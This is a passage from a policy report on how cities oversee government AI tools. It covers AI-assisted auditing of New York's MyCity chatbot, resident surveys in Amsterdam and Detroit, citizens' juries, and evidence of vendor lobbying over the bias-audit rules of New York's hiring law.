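National bodies can run tests that no town could afford, but someone in the city still has to read the findings and set a limit on errors. State auditors found no sign that New York's police had read such findings or set such a limit for their facial recognition software. Scotland offers some evidence that coordination helps councils adopt AI. Eichler (2026) writes in *Report finds uneven AI readiness across councils* that Scottish councils benefit from national programmes and university partnerships, while progress in England is uneven.

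Universities are a good source of statistical skill and cheap labour. The 155 students who searched employers' websites for bias audits did work that New York's enforcement agency had not done. The city's technology office already collaborates with researchers at New York University and The New School on AI policy. In April 2026 Bloomberg Philanthropies and Johns Hopkins University started a forum on AI for mayors (Bloomberg Philanthropies, 2026). According to Axios' *Bloomberg launches global mayors AI group* (2026), its founding members include Boston, London and Tokyo but no small towns, and its activities include research and closed-door meetings with technology executives.

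Universities are better suited to single studies than to ongoing monitoring, because researchers prefer questions that lead to publications and students graduate. A city that relies on a university should agree with it in advance on who will retest a system after the agency has corrected it, and whether the researchers may publish results that embarrass the city.

AI can also do part of the auditing. Auditors who tested New York's MyCity chatbot by hand found that small changes in wording altered its answers. A language model could generate thousands of such variations and pick out the contradictory replies. It could also search contracts for AI products missing from an agency's list. If this cut an assessment from eight weeks to five, New York's four assessors could examine 35 of the city's tools a year (41 per cent) instead of 22.

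The saving would be smaller when auditors spend most of their time obtaining records, as the MyCity auditors did when they waited months for planning documents. Staff would also have to check a sample of the model's findings, since it can miss errors or report false ones. If the city tests a chatbot with a model from the same company, both may make the same mistakes.

These remedies leave open which tools to examine first, how many families a city may wrongly flag for each child in danger it finds, and whether it should use a tool at all. Experts can estimate the consequences of each choice, but reasonable people with the same figures will disagree. These are the decisions on which a council has the best claim to authority and might most usefully consult residents.

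### What residents know and want

Amsterdam surveyed residents about its algorithms in May 2023, while it was testing its Smart Check model on real welfare applicants. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*, the city invited 200 randomly selected members of an existing survey panel, and 99 completed the survey. Of these, 82 per cent said they knew what an algorithm was, but only 52 per cent had known that the city used any. Ninety-four per cent had never heard of the city's algorithm register, which had been public for more than two years.

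After reading definitions and three examples, 68 per cent were at least somewhat interested in giving their views, but 40 per cent did not feel at all able to. Interest varied with the stage of a system's life:

- 90 per cent wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm.
- 64 per cent wanted a say in whether the city used an algorithm.
- 47 per cent wanted to help set priorities for new algorithms.
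- 43 per cent wanted a say in how the city designed them.

With 99 answers, a figure near 50 per cent could be off by about ten percentage points by chance. People who finish a survey about algorithms are also likely to be interested in the subject. If none of the 101 people who didn't finish had any interest, the share interested would fall from 68 to about 34 per cent. That would still be far more people than any city has involved so far.

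The order of these preferences makes sense because a resident who has lost a benefit has a strong reason to challenge the decision, while someone asked about the design of a future system has to imagine how it might matter. One respondent thought that the municipal council, not individual residents, should make decisions about algorithms. That would be sensible if the council asked to see the systems.

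A larger survey in Detroit found more caution than enthusiasm. More than 2,100 residents answered between August and October 2025, and the researchers weighted the results to match the city's population. Forty-one per cent were neutral or unsure about whether AI's benefits to society outweigh its risks, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Detroiters cautious about government use of AI, U-M survey finds* (2026).

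Their views also varied by use. Smart Cities Dive reported that 57 per cent supported using AI to find missing children, while 39 per cent opposed using it to identify crime suspects and 37 per cent opposed using it to manage water and wastewater. Most experts would probably consider a wrongful arrest a greater danger than an error in timing a water pump. Residents may have been thinking of the city's history with water bills and shut-offs, or they may have known little about how a utility would use AI. A city could not tell which from the percentages and would have to ask residents.

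### Listening sessions and citizens' juries

The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation talked with residents in small groups at four library sessions in Queens, which reached 40 to 120 people in total in a city of 8.6 million. The questions it then added to its yearly list required little of the agencies, and no agency had to give up a tool. The office plans more sessions in other boroughs.

The council has also funded a larger programme, the Grassroots AI Education & Engagement Initiative, which pays 22 community organisations to teach basic courses on AI, prepare materials in several languages and hold more than 100 listening sessions, according to the New York City Council. If those sessions each attract as many people as the library ones did, they will reach roughly 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Community groups can reach people who would never attend a meeting held by the technology office,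 including some who depend on benefits. The sessions would contribute more to oversight if the organisers recorded which city systems had caused people trouble and sent the list to the new office.

Getting people to attend open sessions may be difficult. Officials across Michigan report alarming declines in residents' engagement despite using more ways to reach them, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Local officials in Michigan report plummeting engagement with residents despite myriad methods* (2025). Those who do attend are also likely to have stronger views than their neighbours.

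A citizens' jury deals with both problems by selecting a small group that resembles the population and paying its members to study a question. In 2019 organisers in Britain held two such juries on AI, in Coventry and Manchester. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors considered two uses in health care, diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, and two others, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders could go on a rehabilitation programme instead of being prosecuted. They had to choose between more accurate systems and ones that could better explain their decisions.

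The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in the health-care cases. In the other two cases they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because explanations help people find bias and show rejected applicants what to improve. A single citywide rule on explanations would have suited neither set of cases. After hearing from experts on both sides, the jurors made a kind of judgement that an outside auditor can't make for a city.

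The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, drew on the juries in its national guidance on explaining AI decisions. The juries did not decide whether any hospital or police force should use a particular system, so their influence was indirect.

The cost of a jury depends mostly on staff. If a city paid 18 jurors $200 a day for five days, their fees would come to $18,000. If recruitment, facilitators, experts and rooms cost another $60,000, the total would be $78,000. That is under 6 per cent of the New York office's budget, and New York could afford one or two juries a year. In the city of 100,000 people, a jury would cost more than half as much as the only reviewer.

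The smaller city could hold a shorter panel or share one with its neighbours, perhaps on a product they all use. It could also ask the jury a question that applies to several systems, such as when an agency must tell people that software has flagged them. The answer would remain useful after the city replaced the software. However, whoever chooses the question and the experts has considerable influence over what the jurors conclude.

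## Evidence of capture by vendors, agencies and organised groups

In December 2022, New York City deleted two words from its draft rules on hiring software after software companies and business groups asked it to. As a result, fewer tools need a bias audit, but the city refused several of the industry's larger requests. Because the city published its drafts and the letters it received, this is an unusually good case for testing whether vendors captured local oversight of AI, or steered it towards their own interests.

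### Telling capture from other explanations

A weak rule doesn't prove capture. Officials may have found the industry's arguments convincing, lacked the staff to write something better, or made concessions to get any rule at all. Capture is more likely when a change closely matches what the regulated companies requested, when officials could have addressed the same complaint with a smaller change, and when the companies had access that their critics lacked. By contrast, a compromise should give something to each side, and a staff shortage should make the work slow and uneven without consistently favouring the industry.

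Weak enforcement is less clear evidence of capture. Employers benefited when the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) overlooked most of the potential violations that state auditors later found, but there is no evidence that employers asked for this, so neglect is the simpler explanation.

### How the hiring law changed

The council's first version of Local Law 144, introduced in 2020, put the main duties on companies that sell hiring software. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020) explains that sellers would have had to offer buyers an annual bias audit at no extra cost and give them the results. The audits would have covered every group that the city's anti-discrimination law protects, including older and disabled people.

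New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) moved the duty to employers and required tests only for race and sex. It covers hiring and promotion, whereas the bill had also covered other terms of employment. Fortune (2021) reported that the council passed it by 38 votes to 4. Alexandra Givens, who led the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group, told Fortune that the council had recently weakened the bill.

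Part of this has an explanation other than capture. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts, attributes the move to employers mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, since most developers are probably based elsewhere. Not every change narrowed the law, either. The 2020 bill covered tools that automatically filter candidates, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2020) called that definition "underinclusive". The final law covers software that "substantially assist[s]" a human decision, which is arguably broader.

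DCWP then had to define "substantially assist". Its first draft, the *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), set three tests that remain almost unchanged in the final rule. The software's output had to be the only factor, count more than any other, or "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached in another way.

If an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 40 per cent and references 20 per cent, the score doesn't meet the second test, because the interview counts just as much. A score with only 15 per cent of the weight does meet it if ten other factors have 8.5 per cent each. The Center for Democracy & Technology made a similar objection, and pointed out that an employer could avoid the law by using several tools with equal weights.

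DCWP wrote these tests before it received any comments on the draft, so the published letters can't show who influenced the tests, though lobbying records and officials' diaries might. The same draft let applicants request another selection process but did not require employers to provide one, which made a right in the law much less useful.

### What the companies asked for and got

*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* contains the letters on the first draft. LinkedIn and BSA, a software industry association, asked the department to delete "or modify". The US Chamber of Commerce asked it to remove the whole third test, or at least to delete or explain those two words.

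The words mattered because hiring software usually advises people. If a recruiter ranks a candidate third, sees a high score and moves the candidate up to second, the score has modified the recruiter's conclusion but has hardly overruled it. LinkedIn argued that employers would struggle to tell when this had happened. The complaint was fair, but DCWP could have addressed it by explaining "modify", as the Chamber had suggested. Instead, it deleted the word in its second draft and later said the change gave the definition "greater focus".

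A comparison of the letters with DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) shows that other requests had mixed results. The employers' group in the table is the Institute for Workplace Equality. ADP sells payroll and hiring software, and BABL AI sells algorithm audits. ADP and BABL AI wrote in January 2023, and their letters are in a second collection also titled *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

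| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "or modify" | BSA, LinkedIn, US Chamber | Granted |
| Delete the whole third test | Consumer Data Industry Association, US Chamber | Refused |
| Exempt automated searches of résumés | Consumer Data Industry Association, US Chamber | Refused |
| Let a company's own staff do the audit | Consumer Data Industry Association, US Chamber, ADP | Refused |
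| Publish a general statement instead of each group's figures | BSA, LinkedIn, US Chamber | Refused |
| Postpone the law by six months | Institute for Workplace Equality | In effect granted |
| Bar auditors with financial conflicts | Center for Democracy & Technology | Largely granted |
| Publish applicant numbers for tools that give scores | BABL AI | Granted |
| Cover any tool that is an important factor in a decision | Center for Democracy & Technology | Refused |

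*Proposed rules relating to the use of automated employment decision tools* (2022), from the trade association Consumer Data Industry Association, requested changes that, if adopted in full, would have exempted tools that do not produce a final employment decision. The final rule covers such tools, and its example requires an audit of a tool that only screens résumés at an early stage. In the final version, DCWP also widened its definition of machine learning.

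This looks more like partial influence than capture of the whole process. But the industry won on the definition of a covered tool, which decides whether most of the other rules apply. An employer whose tool falls outside the definition needs no auditor, so a strict rule on auditors' independence doesn't affect it. BABL AI told DCWP that tools meeting any of the three tests were extremely rare. The company would gain customers from a wider definition, but its warning is still useful because it knows how employers use the software. City & State's *Heard Around Town* (2023) reported that some of the law's supporters feared business groups would make it toothless.

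*Auditing Work* concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The letters support this conclusion for the words "or modify", but not for the two tests that DCWP had already written. Gerchick and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that lobbying kept disability and age out of the audits. The comments in that study date from January 2023, more than a year after the council decided which groups the audits would cover, so they are weak evidence of what influenced that decision.

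Companies did not drown out other groups in public either. Of the 46 comments on the last draft, *Auditing Work* counted 13 from civil-society groups, ten from software developers and job platforms, six from employment law firms and four from audit firms. Trade unions were poorly represented. The transcript of the January hearing lists ten speakers (DCWP, 2023). Three represented companies that sell hiring software, while others came from a freelancers' union, a Black business graduates' association and the city council. Private meetings may have had a different balance.

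### When lobbying improves a rule

Companies also disagreed with one another. Criteria Corp., which sells recruitment tests that it says use no AI, urged the city to exempt tests like its own and to state that the law's purpose was to "reduce or eliminate" AI in selection. Stigler's theory of regulation predicts this kind of request, since a company can use a rule to hold back a rival product.

Another request improved the rules. For tools that score applicants, the first draft compared groups' average scores. The Institute for Workplace Equality pointed out that this ignores how widely scores vary. If one group averages 50 and another 44, the ratio of the averages is 0.88 whether most scores lie close to the average or far from it. The institute proposed dividing the six-point difference by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is 0.25 when the standard deviation is 24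 and 1.0, a much more serious gap, when it is 6.

DCWP instead compared the share of each group that scores above the overall median. If the groups are equal in size and their scores follow a bell curve, the median in this example is 47. If a tool's scores have a standard deviation of 24, about 55 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. For a second tool with a standard deviation of 6, the shares are 69 and 31 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.45. The draft's measure would have given this second tool a reassuring 0.88. An employers' association had helped to expose discrimination that the draft would have hidden, so showing that a rule matches a group's request is not enough to prove capture.

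### Secrecy and free software

Moving the duty from sellers to employers also made the audits harder to do. An employer needs the vendor's data, but the law does not require the vendor to hand it over. *Auditing Work* reports that one auditor called getting vendors to cooperate one of the biggest obstacles, and that others described non-disclosure agreements that blocked access. The 2020 bill would have required the seller to supply the audit.

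Houston's school district used software from the SAS Institute to rate teachers by their pupils' test results. The company treated its method as a trade secret and the district did not check the scores, so the elected school board had in effect given up the ability to check a system it was responsible for. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' lawsuit to proceed because they had no meaningful way to verify ratings that could get them dismissed. The district agreed to stop using unverifiable scores for dismissals.

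Vendors can have honest reasons for secrecy, such as protecting years of work from competitors. But an auditor can inspect a model without publishing it, so refusing even confidential access suggests that the vendor wants to avoid scrutiny. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 records requests about government algorithms to public bodies in 23 American states. They blamed governments as well as vendors, reporting that public bodies often had not kept adequate records or insisted on the right to disclose them.

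Vendors can bypass a council by giving software away. New Orleans police began using Palantir's analysis software in 2012 without paying for it. Because the arrangement was philanthropic, it did not go through the usual procurement process, and when The Verge reported on it in 2018, key council members said they had not known about it. The city let the arrangement end soon afterwards. Palantir may have wanted to help reduce violence, but it also gained the chance to develop its product with a police force. A council that reviews only contracts above a certain price will miss such cases, so what the software does should determine whether the council reviews it.

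### Dependence on the agencies under review

An agency can weaken its overseers without persuading them, because it holds the records they need. New York's 2018 task force on algorithms never got a list of the systems it was supposed to study. ProPublica reported in 2020 that the city's police were delaying or refusing requests for body-camera footage by the Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against officers. Some delay might reflect the work of finding and redacting recordings, so direct access to an agency's files helps overseers more than a promise of cooperation.

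Appointments create another form of dependence. The police commissioner chooses three of the review board's 15 members. Their experience may help the board judge what officers did, and they are too few to control it. But the commissioner also has the final say on discipline, so the head of the agency can influence both the investigation and its result. The child-welfare agency ACS would have much the same influence if it chose a fifth of a panel reviewing its model and could ignore the panel's findings.

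The power to dismiss an overseer is often more important than the power to appoint one. In November 2018 Mayor de Blasio fired Mark Peters, the head of the city's Department of Investigation, after an outside inquiry found that Peters had exceeded his authority in taking control of the office that investigates the schools. Peters said the mayor resented reports critical of the administration. Both could be true, and the public had no easy way to tell a justified dismissal from retaliation. The public could face the same uncertainty about the city's new AI oversight office if the final law, like the draft, lets the mayor remove its director without stating a reason.

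### Which residents take part

Organised residents can also steer a public body. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns for *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019). They found that speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, long-standing residents and homeowners. Only about 15 per cent of speakers supported the housing proposals, although most voters in the same places had backed affordable housing in a referendum, so the meetings were a poor guide to public opinion.

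Participatory budgets can favour people who are already organised. A school can ask its parents, staff and pupils to vote for a new auditorium. People wrongly flagged by a welfare model are harder to mobilise because organisers don't know who they are. School projects often win in New York, but that alone is not evidence of capture, since residents may want them. Better evidence would be a large difference between the ballot result and the preferences of a random sample of residents who had heard the same arguments.

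Poorer residents can also be the more active participants, as in Porto Alegre, and outreach can change who takes part. New York promotes its citywide vote through local organisations and reaches many people who are still learning English. But an organisation that collects votes may also hope to run one of the projects, so the people it reaches may not choose freely. The city could reduce that risk by barring those organisations from bidding for the projects they promote.

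### How well safeguards have worked

The director of New York City's Independent Budget Office serves a fixed four-year term and is appointed by a committee that includes the comptroller and the public advocate, so the mayor has little control over the office. Legal protection can still fail if nobody enforces it in time. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 federal inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

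**Protected budgets.** In 2019 New York's voters guaranteed the police review board a staff equal to 0.65 per cent of the number of police officers, or about 215 employees for 33,000 officers. The mayor can set the guarantee aside for financial reasons. In early 2024 the board stopped investigating several kinds of complaint, saying it had too few staff. A guaranteed minimum helps only if it is enough for the work, and a financial exception can remove it when it is most needed.

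The final hiring rules bar auditors who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. They do not expressly stop auditors from selling other services to the same client. Some of those interviewed for *Auditing Work* found such consulting more lucrative than audits, and several had audited companies they already knew. American law forbids public companies' financial auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. One auditor said that the guidance left room to pick rows of data that would give "stellar results", but that they would not do this themselves. An AI oversight office could prevent much of this by choosing the auditor and the sample itself.

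Choosing members by lot, as New York's citywide budget programme does, makes it hard for one group to fill the seats with its supporters. But city staff still remove most ideas before the members see them. An assembly that chooses which AI systems to audit should therefore be able to add a system that officials left off the list.

Disclosure clauses like those in Amsterdam's contracts would address the problem Houston had, if the city enforced them. Publishing every refusal to disclose would let a council see which vendors were not complying.

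Outside auditors protect the findings from local pressure, but not the decision about what to do next, as DCWP showed when it refused to fully investigate the state's findings.

### Independence and democratic control

Every protection for an overseer also makes a bad overseer harder to remove. A director with a fixed term and a guaranteed budget might ignore residents' priorities, pursue a personal campaign or approve everything to avoid trouble. Voters can't vote that director out, but they can vote out elected officials who allow a harmful system or block a useful one.

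The best reply is to protect an auditor's power to investigate and publish, and leave decisions to elected officials. An auditor could then report that a model wrongly flags twice as many families in one neighbourhood as in another, and the council could decide whether to stop using it. Voters can judge that decision better if neither the agency nor the mayor can suppress the finding. Choosing what to investigate is also a form of power, so the council should be able to order some audits while the auditor chooses others. A public process for removing a director for misconduct would deal with the worst cases.

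### Capture at higher levels of government

State and national bodies face the same pressures. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose AI systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The version of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament approved that June did not treat them that way. Other companies and some legislators held the same view, so this outcome, like the deletion of "or modify" in New York, is weak evidence that lobbying caused the result. The Act also gained new duties for developers of such systems, which suggests a mixed result there too.

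A national body does not necessarily have better access to information either. The US Federal Aviation Administration had far more engineers than any city will have AI auditors, yet it relied on Boeing employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that the reliance on Boeing employees had created conflicts of interest and weakened oversight.

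Higher levels of government attract more lobbyists, but also more journalists and campaigners. In a small town, a vendor may need to persuade only one department head, and perhaps no reporter will attend the meeting. Moving oversight to a state would help where the state has auditors with no stake in the town's contracts, but it would also give vendors one office to influence instead of hundreds.

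New York's hiring rules left an unusually full record because city law required public notice and comment. Software purchases rarely produce successive drafts that outsiders can compare. Cities could create part of such a record by publishing both the terms they first proposed to a vendor and the contract they signed. A council could then see whether a right to inspect the system was dropped during negotiations, and ask who agreed to drop it.
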